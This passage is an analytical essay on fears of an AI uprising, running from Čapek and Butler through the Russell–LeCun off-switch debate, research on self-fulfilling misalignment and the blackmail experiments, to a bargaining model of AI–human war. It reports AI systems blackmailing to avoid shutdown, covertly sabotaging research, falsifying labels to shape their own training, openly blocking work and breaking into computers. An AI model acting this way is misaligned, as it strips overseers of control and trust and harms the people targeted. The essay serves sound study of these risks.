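Čapek's explanation of the revolt is closer to the modern sceptics' view than his reputation suggests. Domin says that ordinary robots are enormously intelligent, yet millions of them work for years without rebelling. Then Helena persuades Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, to make some robots more like people. He changes only a few hundred, but they become the ringleaders. "They stopped being machines," he says, and now they hate mankind. So in the first robot uprising, the robots revolt only after a scientist adds human feelings to their intelligence.

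Another fear of machines is older and has less to do with workers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, in a New Zealand newspaper. He suggested, perhaps half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than animals because people kept improving them, and that people would end up as their attendants. Butler's machines don't need a grievance to become dominant, because people find them too useful to give up. The historical claim therefore fits *R.U.R.* well but doesn't account for every early version of the fear.

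By 1947 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was using the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that a created being will turn on its maker. In a 2019 survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. They paired the fear of an uprising with the hope of dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over others. That pairing supports the historical claim, since masters who rely on armed or unwilling servants have always had reason to worry about them.

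### Monsters and corporations

Szollosy (2016), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, gives a psychoanalytic account of the fear. People split off feelings they don't want to own, such as violent fantasies, and attribute them to someone or something else, which then seems threatening. In scapegoating, for example, a violent group comes to believe that its victims are out to destroy it. Szollosy thinks that the Terminator and the Borg of *Star Trek* are human violence projected onto machines, and that they also express a worry that science and industry are making people cold and mechanical. *R.U.R.* fits this account too, since Čapek wrote it just after a war in which industry had mechanised killing.

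The human shape of killer robots in films supports Szollosy's reading. A superior machine intelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity would have little use for two-legged soldiers with guns, yet film-makers keep portraying them. Szollosy argues that the robots look like people because they represent people. Film-makers also have a practical reason, since an actor can play a robot shaped like a person.

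An interpretation like this is difficult to test. Szollosy lists several others, including fear of death, of being absorbed into a collective and of a child who returns to destroy its parent, and grants most of them some validity. He is clear that the monsters are evidence of what people fear, not of what robots are or will be like.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to turn the whole Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies behave like this, pursuing one goal obsessively and crushing every competitor. He accepted that the people giving the warnings were probably sincere, but thought they imagined a superintelligence that would stop at nothing because they had taken that attitude themselves. He wrote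 that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Chiang's comparison describes some companies well, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the danger. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) replied that he hesitates to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also parodied the argument by explaining black holes as a projection of star physicists who suck up all the money on campus, and the double helix as a self-portrait of two scientists who worked closely together. Black holes and DNA are real, so the same kind of explanation can't show that AI risk is imaginary.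 Dismissing the risk this way is the genetic fallacy again, and the story about the fear's origins may itself be invented.

Chiang's history also has weak points. Alexander points out that the modern argument came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley adopted it later. Chiang notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies he criticises most, is complacent about AI. If ruthless executives fear AI because they see themselves in it, Zuckerberg should be among the most frightened.

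The comparison with corporations may count against the psychological claim. A corporation has no evolved instincts, yet on Chiang's account it can still do great harm by chasing market share. He would presumably answer that people run corporations and write the rules that reward them, but people also build AI systems and choose what to reward. Chiang later challenged the prediction itself by arguing that AI programs are unlikely to design better and better versions of themselves without end, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Unlike his essay on Silicon Valley, that argument, if correct, would mean the danger is smaller, whatever people's motives for believing in the danger.

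### Why a machine might have no wish to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), supports the psychological claim with an argument about evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made much the same argument that year in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

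1. The drive to dominate evolved in social primates, because it helped them survive and reproduce.
2. AI systems did not come about by natural selection.
3. Intelligence does not produce the drive by itself.
4. So AI systems will not have the drive unless someone builds it in.

The premise about primates is largely sound. Zador and LeCun support it with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

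Orangutans also show that a species can lose nearly everything to a more capable one that has no interest in ruling it, which the premise leaves out. They have lost much of their forest to loggers and palm-oil growers, few of whom wanted to dominate them. The growers wanted the land the orangutans lived on.

Almost nobody disputes that intelligence is different from the wish to dominate. Bostrom uses a more general version of this claim, the orthogonality thesis, to argue that the danger is real. Pinker himself writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine's intelligence guarantees neither that it will be harmless nor that it will try to dominate.

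Pinker calls stories about the paper-clip maximiser self-refuting, because they need an AI clever enough to rearrange matter and rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its owners meant. To him, interpreting people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. But if wanting is separate from being smart, as he argues, a system could interpret an instruction perfectly and still pursue something else. Pinker can avoid the contradiction by adding that engineers will aim the system at what its users intend and test it before they let it control anything important. He does expect this, citing the huge fall in deaths from industrial and transport accidents since the early twentieth century. That is a reasonable case for optimism about engineers, but it rests on their record rather than on the nature of intelligence, so it does not help settle the dispute over Alignment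 Difficulty.

Pinker also reassured readers in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". This is now out of date, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face took over the computers running their own evaluation. But they seem to have done so without any drive to dominate, which fits his main argument.

### The coffee robot and the button

The evolutionary argument depends on the unstated assumption that a machine would try to gain control only if it had a drive to do so. Stuart Russell attacked this assumption in September 2019, in an online debate set off by Zador and LeCun's article. Zador, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, also took part.

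Russell put his coffee-fetching robot into a small decision problem. The robot is rewarded only for getting the coffee. A human nearby may switch it off before it succeeds, and it has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the reward is 1 and the human intervenes with probability p. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, and pressing carries no penalty, its expected reward is 1. So the best policy is to press the button whenever p is greater than zero, even though the calculation includes no hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

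Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If other people stop the robot with probability r after it presses the button, its expected reward is 1 − r, so pressing is better only when r is less than p. LeCun objected that designers would include safeguards. If the robot receives a penalty c for harming the human, pressing gives it 1 − c, which is better only when c is less than p. Since p can't be more than 1, any penalty larger than the value of the coffee makes pressing the worse choice.

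Both objections are correct about the robots they describe. Russell replied that he had claimed only that pressing the button was optimal in the problem he had set up, and that the problem showed how dangerous behaviour could arise without dangerous emotions. This refutes the unstated assumption, but it doesn't show that real machines would behave this way. That depends on whether their designers include the right penalties and on how well people could retaliate. Zador's safeguard also gets weaker as machines get stronger, because r falls.

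Zador offered a subtler version of the projection argument. He said someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which would be correct but unnatural. He thought people fix on killing humans as a solution because humans default to killing, which is rarer in the rest of nature. An all-powerful robot, he argued, could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador may well be right that our history makes violence come to mind first. But Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Such a robot would have taken control away from its owners without hurting anyone.

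LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a task that ends, but not of a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. Russell's counterexample was Facebook, which by LeCun's own account had maximised clicks and then stopped because of the side effects. LeCun saw this as normal engineering, in which people notice a bad effect and correct the objective.

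In response, Bengio pointed out that trial and error worked while mistakes were small and local, but that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people or companies, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. That is a real advantage as long as engineers keep the access to do it, but an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop them, because it would be less likely to achieve that goal if they changed its objective.

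LeCun expected that, if all else failed, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio was less confident. Researchers already train programs to judge the output of other programs, and he noted that the judging programs tend to be biased. A guardian machine could also have faulty goals of its own. LeCun separately argued that any machine is open to physical attack.

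In his most interesting answer, LeCun returned to the orangutans. He argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would have become dominators too. Orangutans do show that an intelligent creature can get by without seeking power over others, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one. But they don't plan over years, and few have ever been in a position where power over others would have helped them. The comparison gives little indication of what a much better planner would do, and it leaves open whether developers will build something more like an orangutan or more like a person.

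By the end of the discussion, Bengio thought the two sides might differ mostly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun also thought the discussion was premature, because in 2019 nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could find new strategies in the real world. Developers now sell agents that do this, at least on computer networks, so that reason for waiting no longer holds.

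### Competition can select without anyone designing

AI systems did not come about by natural selection, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it may shape future ones. Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever members of a population vary, traits pass from one generation to the next, and those traits affect how many copies exist later. AI agents could meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers copy the designs that work, and customers drop the ones that don't.

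Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents rules alongside their goals. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors copy it. To illustrate with invented figures, if 1% of agents start with the looser rule and earn 5% more than the rest, and companies copy agents in proportion to what they earn, the looser agents make up about 57% of the total after 100 rounds of copying, even though nobody intended to make lawbreaking agents common.

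In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks uses "selfish" for agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people, whether or not they are greedy or cruel. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that paper, applies the word to any trait that expands an AI's influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps its developers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder for them to understand. That AI may have been doing exactly what they asked, but its behaviour is selfish in this sense because people end up with less control.

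The same arithmetic can also work against the looser agents, which almost vanish within 100 rounds if inspectors catch them often enough that they earn 5% less than the others. The outcome depends on what the environment rewards, and people still control most of that environment. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the tamer ones, and a company selects in a similar way when it withdraws an agent after a scandal. LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that societies already use laws to correct the aims of people, companies and governments, though he conceded that this sometimes fails.

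Hendrycks expects people to lose control over the selection. In his account, supervisors check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without an error, and companies that insist on checking fall behind those that don't. Later, AI systems design their own successors, and generations become too short for anyone to follow. He calls this hypothetical and speculative, and several steps depend on businesses and governments failing to react. Selection also favours whatever people choose to copy, which could be real obedience or only its appearance. Still, given his argument, Pinker, Zador and LeCun can't rule out a tendency to seek influence just because machines have no evolutionary past. Hendrycks also revives Butler's idea from 1863, which was about competition and dependence and drew little on the idea of a workers' revolt.

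### Trust can be projection too

People can also attribute their better qualities to machines, and Szollosy suggests in a footnote that some utopian hopes for AI may rest on this. An unsigned blog post, *Lemoine Syndrome*, blames the fear that AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged on the human habit of seeing minds in things. The title appears to refer to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. The same habit can lead a user to believe that a chatbot that writes "thank you" is grateful and would remember a kindness.

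Gratitude and mercy evolved, just as dominance did. Biologists explain much of human kindness by the advantages of helping relatives and of returning favours to those who may help again. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms might not work between people and AI systems. If a machine will lack the drive to dominate unless someone builds it in, then by the same reasoning it will lack mercy unless someone builds that in. In *R.U.R.*, the robots' massacre of humans and their decision to spare Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do, are both modelled on human behaviour.

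Some of the sceptics' own reassurances also project human psychology onto machines. Michael Shermer, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes Pinker's complaint that people who predict disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. He offered this as a possibility, not a forecast, but it still models AI on half of the human species. Shermer also quotes the writer Michael Chorost, who says that an AI that wants anything will face rewards and punishments, including punishment from people for behaving badly. Punishment might restrain a machine that had something to lose and expected to be caught, but the fact that a person would feel shame doesn't mean a machine would.

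Hopeful projection could also make a dangerous AI system harder to shut down. Hendrycks suggests that some AI systems may take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments might then give them a right not to be deactivated. A friendly manner is poor evidence that a system deserves such a right.

The comparison between dominance and kindness is imperfect because developers are trying to make their systems considerate and, for the most part, are not trying to make them domineering. A user who trusts an assistant because its developer trained and tested it for honesty is not relying on projection, though this trust is justified only if the tests are reliable.

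### Hatred, revenge and pride

The projection argument correctly rejects the motives that drive most of the stories. Hatred, revenge and pride probably evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with rivals. A reputation for revenge, for instance, discourages attack. A machine planning how to fetch coffee or grow strawberries gains nothing from humiliating anyone. There is no good reason to expect an AI system to resent servitude merely because a person would, or to become loyal once people apologise and treat it better. In *R.U.R.*, Helena tried something similar because she was afraid of the robots, and her attempt gave them the feelings that led to the revolt.

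Not every fictional machine is driven by those motives. In *The Terminator* (1984), the military computer Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and decides within a microsecond to exterminate them. Popular Science dismisses Skynet as an imaginary danger, mainly because its skills are limitless, but attributes its actions to fear and a lack of empathy, not malice. Apart from the fear, Skynet reasons much like Russell's robot, which disables a human because the human might switch it off.

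The argument therefore doesn't refute the claims that power is useful to a machine with almost any goal and that competition could favour agents that gain influence. Its conclusion also allows that a machine could have the drive to dominate if someone built it in. Zador and LeCun write in Scientific American that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, though they expect the robots to remain under human command. An army that trained machines to defeat human opponents would be deliberately building in something close to that drive.

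Developers might also build a drive to dominate into machines without meaning to. Pinker, Zador and LeCun all describe intelligence as a tool that serves whatever goals people give it. That description fits a machine whose designers write down its objective, but a language model gets much of its behaviour by learning to imitate text. Humans, who evolved the drive to dominate, wrote most of that text.

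## Whether AI systems learn conflict from human writing

A language model might behave like a rebellious machine because its training data contains so many stories about them. If so, the fear of an uprising would be both a projection of human conflict and a source of real danger. Researchers call the general idea self-fulfilling misalignment. It applies to news reports and safety research about how AI might misbehave as well as to fiction, because models are trained on all of these. Researchers can test the idea by changing a model's training data and measuring how the model then behaves.

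### From predicting text to playing a part

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. To predict the next line of a story about a ship's computer that has locked out its crew, a model needs some grasp of how such computers behave in stories. It has plenty of fiction to learn from. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

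A pretrained model can continue text in almost any voice. Developers use further training, called post-training, to make it answer as one character, a helpful and honest assistant with a name such as Claude. They show it example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to reward better answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that in situations these examples don't cover, a model relies on the expectations it learned in pretraining.

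They think this happened to the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and very little of it involved an agent using tools such as an email account. They argue that when a test gave the model tools and threatened its existence, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. One of their results fits this account. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name than when it used the name Claude. The good behaviour seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the change of name explains only some of the misbehaviour.

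### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct test of cause is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two versions, they added millions of machine-written documents, including mock research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

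They then asked each version thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a risky situation, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in only some of the questions, so the researchers could check whether any effect extended to the rest.

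| What the model read | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is good evidence that training on text about AI made this small model choose worse answers. It doesn't show that stories of revolt were the cause, because the filter removed general discussion of AI along with villains such as HAL 9000. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a weak effect, six percentage points on the matching questions and none on the others. Random guessing would score 50% on questions with two answers, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Documents about well-behaved AI helped strikingly more.

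After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they added such documents near the end of pretraining instead, the harm could survive post-training. More stories about evil machines therefore need not produce a more dangerous model, and the timing seems to matter.

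These models were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. The post-training also left out several methods that are now common at leading laboratories, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers could not repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

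OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* considers the same hypothesis and accepts that depictions of malicious AI could shape how agents expect AIs to behave. In follow-up tests on OpenAI's models, training on documents about well-behaved AI helped in chats but brought no broad improvement in tests of agents. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped just as much, perhaps because both kinds make a model more familiar with ideas that later training can use.

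### How much later training can undo

The documents a model is trained on early matter most when later training doesn't settle which values it adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) then tested how easily such an effect breaks down, using models of up to 110 billion parameters.

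Researchers trained models to choose crews for imaginary trading ships. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when a cheaper crew is available. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The same method worked in the other direction on a model first trained on text about maximising profit. An invented shipping business is very different from a chatbot's real training. Still, if the result carries over, a small amount of later training could erase lessons from stories about good or bad AI.

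In conversation, the altered model's answers still agreed with the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. This is another reason to be wary of Thorstad's test, in which he asked a chatbot whether it would give everyone tumours.

Developers can use this sensitivity to improve a model. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including areas the training hadn't covered.

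A model can also pick up bad behaviour from stories that contain no machines. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When the model was trained only on the harmless stories, the rate with insulting users was 0.9%. The model also copied characters more readily when they resembled the assistant it already played, so it copied helpful people more than dismissive ones.

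This result weakens the idea that developers could solve the problem by removing robot-uprising stories such as *The Terminator* from the training data, because human writing also contains many stories about capable, polite people who take revenge when wronged. The experiment, however, concentrated such stories at the end of training, and a few of them scattered among billions of pages might have no noticeable effect.

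Associations in human writing may also affect how a model generalises from cheating. In reward hacking, a model collects the reward in training without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its code. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack also went on to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character removed the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar attempt on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It didn't work.

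### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiment on whether models turn against people is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down. The researchers tested whether the agent would threaten to expose him.

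Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version of the test, most models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to an executive's death. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived" and said the study as a whole had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm.

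Many of the models wrote out their reasoning, and some of it resembles that of Russell's coffee robot. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model's stated goal is to serve American interests. It reasons that being shut down would stop it from doing so, and that the affair gives it leverage. This looks like instrumental convergence. But the argument that a machine should resist shutdown to protect its goal also appears in decades of human writing about AI, and the transcript alone can't show whether the model worked the argument out or reproduced it from that writing.

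A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tested whether a model behaves differently when it believes that a scenario is real. It ran a blackmail scenario on a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B and, in some runs, told the model that the mailbox belonged to a real company. The model used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without that statement and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared, which isn't a clear change. Even without the statement, the model rarely mentioned being in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove.

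The role a model is given has a clearer effect. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that telling GPT-4.1 to act as a "principal" cut its blackmail rate in the affair scenario from 65% to 11%. A settled wish to survive by any means should not depend so heavily on an assigned role. Imitation explains the result better, though the model may also have simply been following instructions about how to behave.

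Repeating the original test has become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the published scenarios. The models refused to steal company secrets, and in the other scenario they either refused to blackmail or ran out of space while still arguing against blackmail. Developers and their models may now know these scenarios well, so the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

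### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

*Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Anthropic wrote on X in May 2026 that "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil". News outlets shortened this claim. Leistner (2026) wrote about one such headline, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*.

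Kutasov and colleagues, whose research the post was based on, make a more careful claim. They mainly blame gaps in safety training, which left the model to rely on its expectations about AI. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

Their evidence comes from training models on model-written fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet training on them made misbehaviour less common. Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models they tested had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so they couldn't have learned the right answer from articles about it.

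This shows that stories can change a model's conduct, but not that stories about evil AI caused the original problem, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. Testing that would require removing those stories from a large model's pretraining data, changing nothing else, and repeating the blackmail test. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained comes closest, but it was small, and the filtering also removed most other discussion of AI.

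Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also worked better than only showing it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advises a person facing a moral dilemma, worked equally well. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the help of these methods, scored 0% on the blackmail tests, though Kutasov and colleagues warn that other situations could still lead it to cause harm.

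### The warning from ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, think researchers are reading human motives into results like these. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compares studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

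Those earlier projects began with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signed. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language.

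They apply this to the blackmail study, noting that its designers had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that models can produce blackmail, but not much about how often they would in ordinary use. They also argue that a frightening cover story can make plain confusion look sinister. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order may be doing the same thing as one that wavers between two desserts after contradictory instructions.

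Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of method is fair. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. This comparison shows that we shouldn't infer lasting desires from one performance, but it is less reassuring about the harm a model could do, because an agent with a working email account, unlike an actor on stage, could send a real threat while playing a part. They don't claim that AI systems are safe, and they consider it reasonable to expect models to copy human schemes for deception and power from their training data.

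Some later work includes the controls they asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade records in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that records with this label would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 86% of the time. The error rate was 17% when they said that records with the opposite label would be used this way, and 28% when they didn't mention consequences.

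Since the records stayed the same and only the stated consequence changed, carelessness can't explain the difference. The model falsified a measurement to influence later training, whether or not it "wanted" anything. That resembles one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, keeping one's goals unchanged, though the model was protecting refusals to help with surveillance or with distressing experiments on AI. Most models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the researchers had picked records that touched on values Claude models tend to defend.

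The same study found several other kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a research project it had objected to. Only one of the other 11 models acted covertly, and only once. Most of them, however, sometimes blocked the work openly without permission. In another scenario, where a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Such tampering is close to the opposite of a revolt, because the model does harm by obeying.

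These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and adjusted the scenarios until they did. In 12 of its 20 runs on the research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, so the old objection about staged scenarios still partly applies. Such remarks are hard to interpret, because a model may mention the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes.

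### Power, zeal or imitation

In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions outside simulations. In each case, the agent may have sought power, pursued its task too eagerly, or imitated something people do.

Over-eager pursuit of a task best fits the Hugging Face break-in and the three cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in July, all of which happened while models were working on tests. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki were also working on assigned tasks, but they may have learned the trick with the administrator's username by imitating accounts of online fraud.

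Imitation is a more plausible explanation in a case that Lynch and colleagues call a real-world warning sign. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's code contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Angry posts about rejected work are common on the internet, so the agent had plenty of examples to copy. Zeal is also plausible, because the agent was still trying to get its code accepted.

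All of these cases can be explained without a wish for power, but the explanations can overlap. An agent that pursues a task too eagerly may seize computers because they help, as instrumental convergence predicts. Testing agents under varied conditions would help to separate the explanations. Misconduct that came from imitation should change with the agent's name, its role or how closely the situation resembles a familiar story. Misconduct that came from eagerness to complete the task should stop once it no longer helps. An agent with a lasting wish for power should keep gathering access across many tasks and characters.

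A break-in or a smear does the same harm to its victim even if the agent was only imitating someone. The cause matters more to developers, because how they prevent the next incident depends on it. Training models on better stories and explanations of ethics reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. If over-eager agents caused most of the 2026 incidents, developers will also have to change what they reward and limit what the agents can access.

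## Whether AI systems and people would have reason to fight

People usually explain wars by hatred, pride or fear, and a machine may have none of these. Some political scientists, however, explain war without emotion, in a way that applies to any two parties with different aims. Their explanation also gives a reason to doubt predictions of a machine uprising, because war destroys things that both sides want, so two clever opponents should usually prefer a deal.

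### Why a deal should beat war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked whether rational leaders who considered all the losses from a war could still end up fighting one. He set aside two other explanations for why states fight despite those losses: leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

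Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as territory or computing power. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war does damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B, whoever wins. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war with B over something worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3, which adds up to 0.8 because the war uses up the other 0.2. Both sides would do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, even if they dislike each other and share no values.

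The result assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon doubted that many disputes involve indivisible stakes, since rivals can pay each other or take turns. They could also draw lots, if each trusted the loser to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues for this sort of reason that indivisible stakes are really a problem of trust.

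Fearon found two main ways that rational sides can fail to reach a deal. The first is that they disagree about who would win. If B thinks its chance of winning is 0.7 rather than 0.4, it will demand a share of at least 0.6. A still wants at least 0.5, so no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't convince the other that it will keep the deal later.

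Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's two conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A war that both sides lose by

An example with invented figures shows how a commitment problem can lead to war. A fast-improving AI system and humanity are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of six periods. If they go to war, the winner takes the prize in every remaining period, and each side suffers a single loss of 0.1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6 in the first period and 0.9 in any later period.

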